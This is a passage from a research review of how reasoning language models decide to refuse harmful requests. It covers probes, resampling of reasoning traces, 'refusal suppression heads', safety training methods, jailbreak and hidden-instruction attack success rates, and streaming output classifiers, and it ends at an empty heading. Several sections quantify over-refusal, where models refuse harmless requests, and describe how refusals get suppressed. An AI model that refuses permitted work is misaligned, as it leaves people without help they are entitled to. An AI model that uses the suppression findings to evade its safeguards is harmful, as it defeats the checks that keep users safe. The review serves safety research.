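To find where in the trace the outcome forms, the researchers picked prompts on which the trace clearly mattered. The overall standard deviation of the scores had to be at least 0.43, and the average standard deviation within traces at most 0.03. If every score is 0 or 1 and all five traces are complete, this means two or three traces always led to compliance and the others always led to refusal. If each outcome were a coin flip, fewer than one prompt in a million would show this pattern, so the arithmetic problem above can't explain it.

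They sampled 32 of these prompts for each of two models, the distilled Llama and gpt-oss-20b. They cut each trace after each sentence in turn and had the model write the rest of the trace and an answer ten times from each cut. In the distilled Llama model, the spread of outcomes fell sharply within the first few sentences, and often after just one. In gpt-oss-20b, it fell gradually along the trace.

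A single opening sentence could have an extreme effect. For one request, the distilled Llama's average score over 15 continuations was 0.98 after one opening sentence and zero after another, though both mostly restated the request in nearly the same words. The same openings had broadly similar effects on the Qwen model distilled from R1, perhaps because both models learned the association from R1, which Yamaguchi and colleagues didn't test. But not every opening determined the outcome, since six of the 28 for which they give results led to average scores between 0.2 and 0.8 in the Llama model.

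SafeKey's training puts the decision one sentence later, after the model has restated the request. In the distilled Llama model, the restatement often determines the outcome before the model has considered the request. The model seems to be continuing the text the way it happened to begin, more than weighing the request.

Deliberative alignment may not be the reason gpt-oss-20b decides more slowly than the distilled Llama. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation may be part of the explanation, since a distilled model learns to imitate traces and may copy the form of deliberation without its function. They acknowledge that the two models also differ in size. The prompts differed too, because each model was tested on ones it was uncertain about. The published examples for the distilled Llama include a request for help with identity theft, while those for gpt-oss-20b include a question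 about what might unintentionally trigger thoughts of self-harm and a request for a post arguing that surrogacy should be illegal. The gpt-oss-20b examples give a model much more to think about, so harder prompts may partly explain why it took longer.

### Predicting the outcome from the first token

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, released in June 2026, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora of Princeton University looked for the decision instead in the activations of Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and gpt-oss-20b. The safer models refuse nearly everything on standard benchmarks, which leaves little to predict, so the researchers chose 2,500 harder prompts, most of them jailbreaks. They also used 6,750 harmless prompts of kinds that models tend to refuse. Each model answered each prompt once, and an answer counted as a refusal if at least three of four safety classifiers labelled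 it one.

Their probe is a logistic regression, like the one Yin and colleagues used. It reads the final layer's activations at the first token of the trace and predicts whether the answer will be a refusal. By then the model has read the whole prompt but written at most a word.

Ri and colleagues report the probe's accuracy as an AUROC. This is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random prompt the model went on to refuse than to a random prompt it answered. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The probe's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95.

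Their detailed results for harmful and harmless prompts combined are a little higher, from 0.90 to 0.97. Combining them makes the task easier, because a probe can raise its score just by telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. The lower range appears to come from scoring the two kinds separately, where this shortcut doesn't help. Yin and colleagues didn't score their probe separately on each kind.

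The researchers set a threshold to turn the probe's ranking into yes-or-no predictions. These predictions were right between 76% and 88% of the time, averaged over refusals and compliances.

A probe that saw only the first word did at best slightly better than chance, with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.60, so the information was in the activations but not yet in the text. To find where it came from, Ri and colleagues trained separate probes at 20 positions in the prompt. In all four models, the probes did poorly over most of the prompt and improved sharply near the end. Some of this is unavoidable, since a model that reads from left to right can't judge a request before it reaches the part that matters. Still, the results show that the signal is present before the trace begins.

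### How much answers vary after part of a trace

The same researchers also tested how firmly a partial trace fixes the outcome. They sampled eight traces for each prompt and cut each one after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. From each cut they sampled eight answers. If q is the share of those eight answers that are refusals, the measure, which they call continuation variance, is

V = average of 4 · q · (1 − q)

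over the sampled traces. The product q(1 − q) is zero when all eight answers agree and reaches its maximum of ¼ when they split evenly, so multiplying by 4 gives a scale from 0 to 1.

A model that flips a fair coin for every answer has an expected score of 0.875 over eight answers. Only an even split scores 1, and eight flips often come out five to three or six to two. For n flips, the average of q(1 − q) is ¼ · (1 − 1/n), so the expected score with n = 8 is 1 − 1/8.

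All four models' average scores were already below 0.2 after a fifth of the trace and fell further later in the trace. If one of the eight outcomes differs from the rest, the score is 4 × ⅛ × ⅞, or about 0.44. An average below 0.2 therefore means that more than half of the partial traces led to eight identical outcomes.

But the coin flip is too easy a comparison for some models. Qwen3-8B complied with 86.9% of the harmful prompts and refused 6.0% of the harmless ones in the main test set. If it decided at random at those rates, it would score only about 0.29. Phi-4-Reasoning complied with 47.3% of the harmful prompts and refused 38.5% of the harmless ones, so random decisions at its rates would score about 0.85. A score below 0.2 is therefore impressive for Phi-4-Reasoning, whose outcomes are nearly balanced, but much less so for Qwen3-8B.

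Ri and colleagues describe sampling final answers from each cut, and in a related test they force the model to answer as soon as the trace stops. If they also did that when sampling from each cut, their measure shows how consistently a model would answer at that moment, but not whether the rest of the trace would have changed the answer. A model that always complied when cut off at 20% and always refused when cut off at 60% would score zero at both points, even though it reversed its decision in between. Yamaguchi and colleagues avoided this problem by letting the model finish its trace after every cut.

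The claim that outcomes rarely change after a fifth of the trace has some other support. Switching the trace off left the usual outcome unchanged for at least 70% of prompts in every model. Together, the results are good evidence that most outcomes are predictable early, though the exact figure of one fifth is less certain.

### A refusal signal that collapses at the end

This seems to conflict with the "refusal cliff", a late drop in the refusal score that Yin and colleagues reported in October 2025 in poorly aligned models. Until the drop, these models scored about as high as better-aligned models of the same family. The score dropped little or not at all in Phi-4-Reasoning and a Qwen3 reasoning model, which the researchers consider well aligned, and in such models it could even rise towards the end.

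The drop falls on the tokens that close the trace. These are almost the same in every reply, so their own content can't explain why the score falls after harmful requests. Something earlier in the text must be affecting the activations there. Models carry information from earlier tokens to later ones through components called attention heads, of which each layer has many. Yin and colleagues therefore took the output of one head at a time and passed it through the probe alone:

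s = wᵀΔh + b

Here Δh is what that head adds to the model's activations at the drop, and w and b are the probe's learned weights and constant. A low s means the head pushes the probe towards compliance. Most heads had little effect, but a small number, mainly in the later layers, pushed strongly against refusal. The researchers call these "refusal suppression heads".

The researchers then set the output of these heads to zero. In two models distilled from R1, removing the 3% that contributed most against refusal lowered the harmful compliance rate from between 19% and 38%, depending on the model and benchmark, to below 10%. This is stronger evidence than the probe alone provides, because changing something inside the model also changed its answers.

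But this test used only harmful prompts. If the same heads help a model answer any question that sounds risky, removing them would also increase over-refusal. Yin and colleagues also warn that removing many heads can make a model's text incoherent, which is why they removed only 1% and 3% of heads when measuring answers. A less coherent reply is less likely to count as harmful, so some of the improvement could come from damage to the model.

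### Repairing the drop with selected training data

Removing heads is awkward in practice, so Yin and colleagues used the drop to choose training data instead. For each example they computed

misalignment = I − I′

where I is the highest refusal score during the trace and I′ is the score at the end. A large difference suggests that the model noticed the problem and complied anyway. If so, it should need little further training to act on what it noticed. The researchers fine-tuned two models distilled from R1 on the examples with the largest differences and compared this with other ways of choosing from the same data. The table shows harmful compliance rates.

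| Training data | Examples | JailbreakBench, 8B | JailbreakBench, 7B | WildJailbreak, 8B | WildJailbreak, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| Everything | About 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Chosen by keywords | 21,566 | 1.0% | 2.5% | 5.2% | 2.4% |
| Chosen by a language model | 5,616 | 4.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| Chosen by the size of the drop | 700 | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

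The paper's abstract gives the share of data its method used as 1.7%, but the introduction gives it as 1.3%. The abstract is correct, allowing for rounding, because 700 of 40,000 examples is 1.75%. A share of 1.3% would be about 520 examples, which matches no figure in the table. The introduction also says the method brought harmful compliance below 5%, but three of the four results are 5% or 6%.

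Even with these corrections, training on 700 examples achieved most of what training on 40,000 did. It also did slightly less damage to general ability. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 45.4% to 44.7% with the 700 examples and to 42.9% with the full set. But the comparison did not include a model trained on 700 randomly chosen examples. SAFEPATH's original results came from only 40 harmful prompts, so a small random sample might have worked nearly as well. The repair is therefore only weak evidence that the drop is what goes wrong in these models.

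### Why the studies point to different moments

Part of the disagreement comes from treating a predictable outcome as a decision already made. Someone who knew a model well could guess many of its refusals from the prompts alone, but this would not show that the model had already decided. A probe on the first token may similarly detect how blatant a request is, or how closely it resembles the training examples, which would predict the outcome even if the model decided much later.

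Resampling has a similar problem. Suppose a model reliably notices that a request is harmful, then persuades itself that the user is probably a researcher, and complies. Every continuation from its first sentence would end in compliance, so the outcome would appear to be decided there, even though the reversal happens later. Yamaguchi and colleagues showed that the choice of opening sentence causes the outcome, which is more than a probe can show, but the opening may affect the outcome only through the reasoning that follows it.

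*Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) found that refusal in the distilled Llama model depends on both the activations and the written trace, and that neither accounts for it alone.

Noticing harm and deciding to refuse are also separate inside a model. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary chat models' activations at two positions: the last token of the user's request, and the last token of the whole prompt, which includes a few formatting tokens after the request. Activations at the first position grouped requests by whether they were harmful, while those at the second grouped them by whether the model would refuse. A harmful request that the model was about to answer was therefore grouped with harmful requests at the first position and with accepted requests at the second.

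To test causation, the researchers asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm and adjusted the activations before the reply. Shifting them in the direction associated with harmfulness changed the answer from no to yes, but shifting them in the direction associated with refusal generally didn't. The findings on the medical model in *What the model knows but does not say* are consistent with this. Signs of concern appeared early, while signs of refusal were largely absent until the model began to write and were concentrated at the start of the answer.

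To measure the refusal cliff, Yin and colleagues trained a probe only on activations from the final token before the answer, then applied it to every token in the trace. At that final token, a low score before a harmful answer is a correct prediction. The high scores earlier in the trace are harder to trust, because there the probe may be responding only to harmful subject matter. The apparent collapse of a refusal could therefore be partly a change in what the probe measures.

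Yamaguchi and colleagues computed the average difference in activations between refusals and compliances, once at the end of the prompt and once over the reasoning trace. The two differences generally had little in common, which suggests that a probe for one position can't be relied on at another.

Ri and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the separation between refusals and compliances afresh at each point t in the trace:

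J(t) = (squared distance between the two groups' average activations) / (spread within the groups)

J was high at the first token, low through the middle of the trace and high again at the end in all nine models studied. This partly agrees with the cliff finding, although the pattern looks like the opposite. If a model's activations look much the same in mid-trace whether it will refuse a harmful request or comply with it, J will be low there, and a probe trained on harmful subject matter may give both cases a high score. At the end, the two cases separate, and the probe's score drops for those in which the model complies. J could also be low in the middle because traces about different subjects contain different words at the same relative position, which increases the spread within each group even if the model's decision hasn't changed.

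Prompt difficulty explains much of the remaining difference. Yamaguchi and colleagues located the decision only on prompts whose outcome depended on the trace, whereas Ri and colleagues averaged over their whole collection. An average can be low even when a large minority of cases are undecided. If 20% of the partial traces left both outcomes equally likely and the rest always gave the same outcome, continuation variance would be 0.2 × 0.875, or 0.175, still below 0.2. So gpt-oss-20b can settle most requests early and still decide others gradually.

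The same thing happens outside safety. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) used probes to predict five models' final answers before the models began to reason. The AUROC was at least 0.988 in every model on questions about anachronisms, but between 0.688 and 0.878 on logic puzzles, where writing out the reasoning helped most. Models seem to work out an answer in the trace when they can't do so without it. A blatantly harmful request is presumably more like the anachronism questions, and a request with an unclear purpose more like the logic puzzles.

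The models were also trained differently, but training doesn't clearly separate them. The distilled Llama settled on its decision early and gpt-oss-20b did so gradually. Qwen3-8B, like the distilled Llama, learned to reason from a larger model's outputs without reinforcement learning, but Yamaguchi and colleagues didn't run the sentence-by-sentence test on it. Which models count as well aligned also depends on the test. Yin and colleagues put a Qwen3 reasoning model on the safer side, while Qwen3-8B complied with nearly nine in ten of the harmful prompts that Ri and colleagues used. If a model can comply that often without a cliff, reasoning models must also fail in ways other than losing a refusal at the last moment.

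### What remains in conflict

The findings on the distilled Llama model are the hardest to reconcile. Yamaguchi and colleagues report that its first sentence often determines whether it will comply. But Yin and colleagues report that models of this kind keep a tendency to refuse until the trace is almost over, when it is suppressed. That tendency should not last so long if the first sentence has already committed the model to complying.

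When Yin and colleagues cut the trace short and made the model answer, it refused more often. SAFEPATH reports the same effect from closing the trace at once. So these models sometimes comply after reasoning with requests that they would have refused without it, and something in the trace must cause the change. The simplest way to reconcile the findings is that the probe detected harmful subject matter and there never was a refusal, but that wouldn't explain these experiments. The early opening and the late reversal could both be real if certain openings reliably lead to traces in which the model eventually reasons its way out of refusing.

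One experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would take the prompts on which the trace matters, cut each trace at many points, and have the model continue from every cut in two ways, by answering immediately and by finishing the trace first. If the model complies both ways from the second sentence onwards, it decided early and the high refusal scores are misleading. If it refuses when it must answer immediately but complies when it finishes the trace, the reversal is real, and the last cut at which it still refuses shows where the reversal happens.

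The disagreement over gpt-oss-20b is milder. Its outcomes are mostly predictable from the first token, yet they form gradually on selected prompts, and the difference in prompts may be enough to explain both findings. The studies don't establish how many ordinary requests fall into the uncertain group. Yamaguchi and colleagues used strict thresholds to select prompts from benchmarks that already contained many borderline cases, and Ri and colleagues deliberately chose difficult prompts. Neither collection resembles what users actually send, so neither can show how often a provider would gain by letting the model think before deciding.

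It is also unclear how far these findings apply to the leading products of late 2026. All the models in the three studies are open-weight and fairly small. OpenAI's finding that models with better pretraining can do more reasoning without a trace suggests that newer models may decide on more requests before they write anything. But safety training may have the opposite effect. The leading products receive much more of it than DeepSeek appears to have given its distilled models, and gpt-oss-20b, the only model here with documented deliberative alignment, is also the one whose decision most clearly formed gradually during the trace.

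## Whether reasoning about safety improves decisions or only produces more refusals

OpenAI argued for deliberative alignment because giving a model time to reason before answering would reduce both harmful compliance and over-refusal. If reasoning reduces one error only by increasing the other, a developer could get much the same result without the extra computation by making the model slightly stricter or more lenient.

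### Turning the reasoning off

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora compared four open models with and without a reasoning trace. They sampled 32 answers to each prompt in each setting and took the majority outcome. The outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful. Where reasoning changed the outcome, it tended to make Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning comply with more harmful and harmless requests. It made gpt-oss-20b refuse more of both, so no model improved both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones.

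So reasoning by itself doesn't usually produce more refusals. In three of the four models it produced fewer.

A majority count misses smaller shifts, so the researchers also counted any movement in the right direction. Phi-4-Reasoning did slightly better on this measure, but the overall result did not change. They also varied the length of the trace, and most models complied more when it was longer. Forcing a model to reason past its natural stopping point, by blocking the marker that closes the trace, made little difference.

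These prompts were again deliberately hard, and easier ones can fail to reveal over-refusal. For example, gpt-oss-20b refused 7.9% of the harmless prompts in XSTest but 58.1% of those in the hard part of OR-Bench. Much of the evidence that methods such as RECAP avoid over-refusal comes from XSTest, and that finding might not hold on harder prompts.

Larger models show a similarly small effect. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that turning on reasoning in Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 and two Qwen3 models changed the rate of non-compliance by at most 1.5 percentage points. Reasoning had more effect on how Qwen3-32B refused, reducing the share of its refusals that gave no explanation from 18.3% to 8.9%. Decisions could still improve without changing the total, if a model refused more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones. But *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary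 on LessWrong, notes that extended thinking raised that model's refusals of harmless requests, though the overall rate was only 0.23%.

### Changes of mind in the trace

Traces often look like deliberation. A model raises a concern, thinks of an innocent explanation, then worries again. Ri and colleagues tested whether these swings affect the answer. They took 500 prompts, sampled four traces for each, and had three language models label every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Wherever a trace swung from one side to the other, they cut it before and after the swing and sampled 100 answers from each cut. The effect of the swing is

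Δ = s · (q(after) − q(before))

where q is the share of answers that are refusals, and s is +1 for a swing towards refusal and −1 for a swing towards compliance. If a trace starts to sound worried and the refusal rate rises from 20% to 70%, Δ is 0.5.

Only 15% to 34% of traces contained a swing, and 71% to 92% of the swings had no statistically significant effect. About three quarters of the swings came when at least 95% of the sampled answers already agreed, so the outcome was nearly certain despite the wavering in the text. Of the significant swings, 87% to 98% moved the answers in the direction their wording suggested. Real deliberation therefore seems to occur in these models, but rarely.

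Significant effects were rare, but the share of swings that had one was highest in gpt-oss-20b. It averaged 0.32 swings per trace, of which 0.09, or more than a quarter, had a significant effect. Qwen3-8B averaged 1.20 swings per trace, of which only 0.10 did. This fits Yamaguchi and colleagues' finding that gpt-oss-20b settles uncertain cases gradually.

The test probably misses some real effects. With 100 answers from each cut, a rise in the refusal rate from 50% to 60% would usually not be significant. The model also had to answer as soon as the trace was cut, so a sentence that mattered only through the reasoning it led to would appear to have no effect. The labels are also uncertain, since all three language models agreed on only 64.4% of the text segments checked.

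### Nine attempts to make models reason about safety

Perhaps these models reason badly about safety because nobody has trained or prompted them to do it well. Ri and colleagues tested nine methods on the same four models. Three act while the model writes:

- SAFEPATH, in a version without training, opens the trace with its fixed safety phrase.
- PSR has the model check every 32 tokens whether its text is harmful, and discards the latest 32 if it is.
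- SafeRemind inserts a question about possible harm when the model's uncertainty about the next token drops sharply.

The others train the model:

- STAR-1 fine-tunes it on 1,000 examples of reasoning about a safety policy.
- SafeKey adds its two objectives about the key sentence to similar fine-tuning.
- R1-ACT fine-tunes it on traces that assess the harm in a request before going further.
- ThinkSafe fine-tunes it on safe traces that the model wrote itself, some of them after an instruction to refuse.
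- STAIR searches for better and worse lines of reasoning and trains the model to prefer the better ones.
- RAPO uses reinforcement learning to match the amount of safety reasoning to the risk in the prompt.

None of the 36 combinations of method and model lowered both error rates. The table shows some of them. The last column gives safety calibration, which *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* (2026) defines as the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. A perfect model would score 100, and a model that refused both kinds of prompt equally often would score zero.

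| Model and method | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 86.9% | 6.0% | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, SAFEPATH | 68.2% | 13.5% | 18.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, ThinkSafe | 30.9% | 44.6% | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, RAPO | 34.7% | 35.0% | 30.3 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning, original | 47.3% | 38.5% | 14.2 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning, SAFEPATH | 31.9% | 71.9% | −3.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b, original | 26.5% | 44.9% | 28.6 |
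| gpt-oss-20b, ThinkSafe | 18.8% | 52.3% | 28.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b, STAR-1 | 71.7% | 14.8% | 13.5 |

Ri and colleagues conclude that the methods mostly trade one error for the other, so that models comply with fewer harmful prompts but refuse more harmless ones. This is fair to the methods, and even too favorable, for gpt-oss-20b, since none raised its calibration by more than a point and STAR-1 halved it. The conclusion is too harsh for Qwen3-8B. ThinkSafe made that model refuse 56 percentage points more of the harmful prompts and 39 points more of the harmless ones, which is a net gain in calibration, though many users would find the extra refusals of harmless prompts too high. Some of the gain may come from the model simply refusing more often, because a model that complies with nearly everything has a calibration score close to zero however well it can tell requests apart.

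The result for STAR-1 may be due more to fine-tuning than to reasoning. The researchers applied each method's published data and settings unchanged to every model. STAR-1 adjusts all of a model's weights, so it could have overwritten some of the safety training that gpt-oss-20b already had.

The methods didn't produce more deliberation either. The methods that act while the model is writing reduced the number of swings, or the number with a significant effect, in 22 of 24 comparisons. ThinkSafe and STAIR, which train on the model's own traces, reduced both numbers, but STAR-1 and SafeKey, which use traces from elsewhere, left the number of significant swings roughly unchanged.

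If the four classifiers that labelled the answers made similar mistakes, those mistakes would affect these error rates, especially for answers that help only in part. The comparison also leaves out RECAP and PreSafe, which had the best results on both errors elsewhere, so it doesn't rule them out.

### Evidence that more reasoning resists attacks

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), which had o1-preview and o1-mini reason for different lengths of time while under attack. In some tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore planted text that pushed it towards a wrong answer. In others, it read a web page containing misleading instructions. In most settings, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as reasoning increased, although the researchers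 hadn't trained the models against the attacks.

The models were also harder for people to attack when they reasoned more. Forty testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts to get a forbidden answer at the lowest of five reasoning levels, about 16 at each of the middle three, and 22.6 at the highest.

More reasoning helped much less when an automated attacker could reword harmful requests freely. The attacker succeeded within a few attempts however much the models reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues think this reflects ambiguity in the requests more than weakness in the models, because the rewording often removed any sign of bad intent, so answering no longer clearly broke OpenAI's policy. That explanation is reasonable, but it limits what the study can show about refusals. The study shows that reasoning helped the models apply a clear rule under pressure, but it shows less about whether reasoning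 improves decisions on borderline requests, as OpenAI hoped, because the rule for those isn't clear.

The study also didn't measure over-refusal. Zaremba and colleagues point out that extra reasoning, unlike many defences, improves performance on ordinary tasks. But a model can get better at mathematics and still refuse too many questions about medicine.

Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller open models also resist attacks better when they reason for longer, but that longer reasoning makes them easier to attack if attackers can see the reasoning trace. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps mainly when a model is already fairly robust. One model that reads both images and text gained little from extra reasoning until the researchers strengthened the part that processes images.

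The benefit may also shrink as models improve. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports tests of whether instructions hidden in the material a coding agent reads could take control of it. Attacks on the older Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 7.03% of the time with thinking on and 17.44% with it off. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.56% of the time with thinking on and 0.41% with it off, so thinking no longer gave any advantage.

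### Comparisons across many models

Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, tested 32 open models and found that the three safest were all reasoning models. They take this as strong evidence that reasoning improves safety. But the developers of those three models also train for safety differently from other companies, and the ranking counts unsafe replies but not over-refusals.

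Their comparison within models is less favourable to reasoning. On one benchmark, four models that can reason or answer directly gave unsafe replies to 16.3% of requests with reasoning on and 9.3% with it off. Part of this gap comes from counting harmful text in the reasoning trace. When only the answers were counted, the rate with reasoning was 10.8%. By that measure, the three Qwen3 models did worse with reasoning than without it, while GLM-4.5-Air did better. Reasoning helped more consistently when an attacker had supplied the start of the reply, because it gave the model a chance to recover.

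*When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* measures how often models comply with harmful prompts and how often they refuse harmless ones. It compares five reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts in each of three runs.

| Reasoning model | Ordinary model | Calibration, reasoning | Calibration, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek V3 | 71 | 54 |
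| QwQ 32B | Qwen 2.5 72B | 74 | 72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52 | 65 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | Qwen3 235B Instruct | 43 | 65 |
| o4-mini | GPT-4.1 Mini | 47 | 83 |

Only R1 was clearly better than the model it was paired with. OpenAI's o4-mini refused 96% of the harmful prompts, which would put it near the top of a ranking like Li and colleagues', but it also refused 49% of the harmless ones.

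Most of these pairs differ in more than reasoning. The fairest comparison is between the two Qwen3 models, which share a base model, and the ordinary one did better on both harmful and harmless prompts. However, when the researchers told o4-mini to answer without reasoning, its calibration fell from 45 to 22, so reasoning may help this model even though GPT-4.1 Mini does better without it. This is uncertain because the same instruction also lowered the scores of several models that ignored it and kept reasoning.

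The researchers also sorted traces by type. When a trace described the decision as difficult, the model was right on 81% of both harmful and harmless prompts. When a trace assessed the request but described the decision as obvious, the model was right on 61% of harmful prompts and 97% of harmless ones. This may not mean that harder thinking leads to better decisions, because a trace that identifies no risk will usually come before compliance, which is right for harmless prompts and wrong for harmful ones.

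On 50 ordinary user queries, every model scored at least 68, so the large gaps appear mainly on prompts chosen to be difficult. Anthropic's results for Opus 5 also suggest that a model can keep both kinds of error low. As a coding agent, it refused 89.0% of malicious requests and completed 99.8% of the legitimate security tasks. But these figures reflect all of its training, so they don't show how much reasoning contributed.

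### Training the reasoning to consider both sides

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, agree that reasoning in open models is often a "rubber stamp" for a decision already made. They blame training that discourages a model from exploring what a harmful reading of the request would involve. They wanted models to reason about safety as they can about mathematics, by trying a wrong approach, noticing the error and recovering.

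Their model, SEAR, has 1.5 billion parameters. On harmful prompts, its training rewards the trace and the answer separately:

R(trace) = min(harm in the trace, 0.3)

R(answer) = 1 − harm in the answer

A classifier scores harm from 0 to 1. The cap of 0.3 keeps the model from increasing its reward by making its traces ever more harmful. On harmless prompts, the reward depends on helpfulness.

Kim and Kumar combined safety under attack, S, and compliance with harmless requests, C, into one score, √((S² + C²)/2). SEAR scored 0.930, compared with 0.892 for the same model trained only on the safety of its answers and 0.909 for an earlier safety-trained model with 7 billion parameters. The formula is an odd choice, because a model that refused everything would score 0.71, slightly more than a model that scored 0.70 on both S and C. This hardly matters near the top of the scale. SEAR's plain average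 of S and C must be at least 0.927, while the other two models' averages can be at most 0.909, so the average did rise. We can't tell from the score alone whether both S and C rose.

This is some of the better evidence that training a model to reason differently can improve its decisions. The training also produces traces with more harmful content, which would be a serious drawback for any provider that shows traces to users.

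A model may not need to write out its reasoning to make fewer mistaken refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared safety training on stock refusal statements, on explanations of why a request is a problem, and on both together. Models trained only on the explanations answered many more harmless prompts that looked risky, while still complying with few harmful ones. Prompting the models to think step by step had small and inconsistent effects.

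### What safety training costs in reasoning ability

Safety training can also make a reasoning model worse at reasoning. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter model s1.1 on 1,000 safety examples of two kinds. DirectRefusal examples have a short, fixed trace followed by a refusal, while SafeChain examples have long traces about safety. Reasoning accuracy in the table is the average over three mathematics and science tests.

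| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| With SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training had made the model more capable and much less safe. DirectRefusal reversed both changes and left the model worse at reasoning than it was before that training. SafeChain preserved most of the reasoning ability but fixed only about half of the safety problem. In another model, LIMO-32B, SafeChain lowered accuracy on the science test from 49.5% to 41.4% without making the answers any safer.

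The 0.8% flatters DirectRefusal, because Huang and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal, which rose sharply when Lee and colleagues tested this kind of training.

Huang and colleagues say the trade-off between safety and reasoning ability seems unavoidable when a developer trains reasoning first and safety afterwards. Their training method probably made it worse, because the safety stage included no ordinary reasoning problems to maintain the skill. RECAP includes mathematics problems in its training and didn't lower its models' mathematics scores.

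## How long an output classifier should wait before it stops an answer

A streaming classifier doesn't change the model it guards, so it can't damage the model's reasoning as safety training can. The difficulty is deciding when to stop an answer. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), a technical report from Astroware AI, gives the example of an answer that opens "To synthesise this compound, you would first need". The next words could begin a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure. Stopping the answer here will cut off some legitimate chemistry, but waiting for certainty may let the procedure through. Ideally, the classifier would stop a harmful answer at its onset, the point where the content first becomes harmful, and never stop a harmless one.

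Checking an answer more often makes a classifier more likely to stop a harmless one, because a single false alarm ends the answer. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags harmless text in 0.1% of its checks and that its errors are independent. If it checks only the complete answer, it stops 0.1% of harmless answers. If it checks after each of 160 tokens, it stops 14.8%. Errors on neighbouring tokens usually occur together, so the real figure would be lower, but a classifier that checks every token still needs some protection against isolated false alarms.

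### Counting flagged tokens

One solution is to wait for a fixed number of flags. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, built a "streaming content monitor" that labels each token as it arrives and stops the answer once it has labelled k tokens harmful, whether or not they are consecutive. Raising k increased precision (the share of stopped answers that were harmful) from about 84% to 98% but reduced recall (the share of harmful answers stopped) from about 99% to 91%. The researchers suggest a small k for children's services and a larger one for customer service, where false alarms annoy people more.

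This method needs training labels for individual words. Li and colleagues had a language model mark the harmful sentences in each answer, then labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in those sentences as harmful. The labels are crude, since a harmful sentence can contain many harmless nouns, but they make k easy to interpret. It is roughly the number of content words from harmful sentences that an answer can contain before the classifier stops it.

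The researchers compared the monitor with classifiers of the same size trained on complete answers. They tested those classifiers on complete answers and, token by token, on unfinished ones. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless answers.

| Parameters | Full-answer classifier, complete answers | Full-answer classifier, unfinished answers | Streaming content monitor |
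|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 95.7 | 88.8 | 95.6 |
| 1.5 billion | 98.2 | 87.8 | 97.9 |
| 7 billion | 92.8 | 78.6 | 97.5 |

A provider can't simply run a classifier built for complete answers on partial ones. The monitor did about as well as full-answer checking at the two smaller sizes and better at the largest. It stopped harmful answers after 18% of their tokens on average. Stopping early is probably easier on this dataset than elsewhere, because nearly half the sentences in its harmful answers are harmful, and the harmful words are spread fairly evenly throughout.

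The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes Qwen3Guard-Stream, which scores every token and stops the answer when it flags two in a row. A single flagged token can't end an answer. Alibaba Cloud sells a moderation service based on the same technology.

The team trained this classifier on automatically generated onset labels. It cut each harmful answer after every token and had several language models continue from there. A token passed the first test if at least 85% of the resulting answers were unsafe or "controversial", a label for content that some policies allow. Models sometimes continue harmless text in a harmful way, so the team added a second test, in which a large model judged only the text up to that token. The first token to pass both tests became the onset. The team labelled all tokens before the onset safe and gave the onset and all later tokens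 the label of the whole answer.

This takes a lot of computation. *Kelp* (2025) avoids it by training a streaming classifier with labels for complete answers only, and reports higher F1 scores than Qwen3Guard-Stream on most of the datasets in its comparison.

Qwen3Guard-Stream scored about two points lower than the version that reads complete answers. To test its timing, people marked the first unsafe sentence in each of 813 harmful answers, and the classifier first flagged content in that sentence about 86% of the time. It was slower on replies that included a reasoning trace, catching unsafe content within 128 tokens in about 67% of cases. Traces are informal and loosely organised, which makes it harder to tell where harm begins.

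The streaming version also takes much less compute than running the full-answer version repeatedly. If the full-answer version reread the whole answer so far after every 32 tokens, it would process 1,760 tokens to check a 320-token answer, while the streaming version would process each token once.

### Stopping on a forecast

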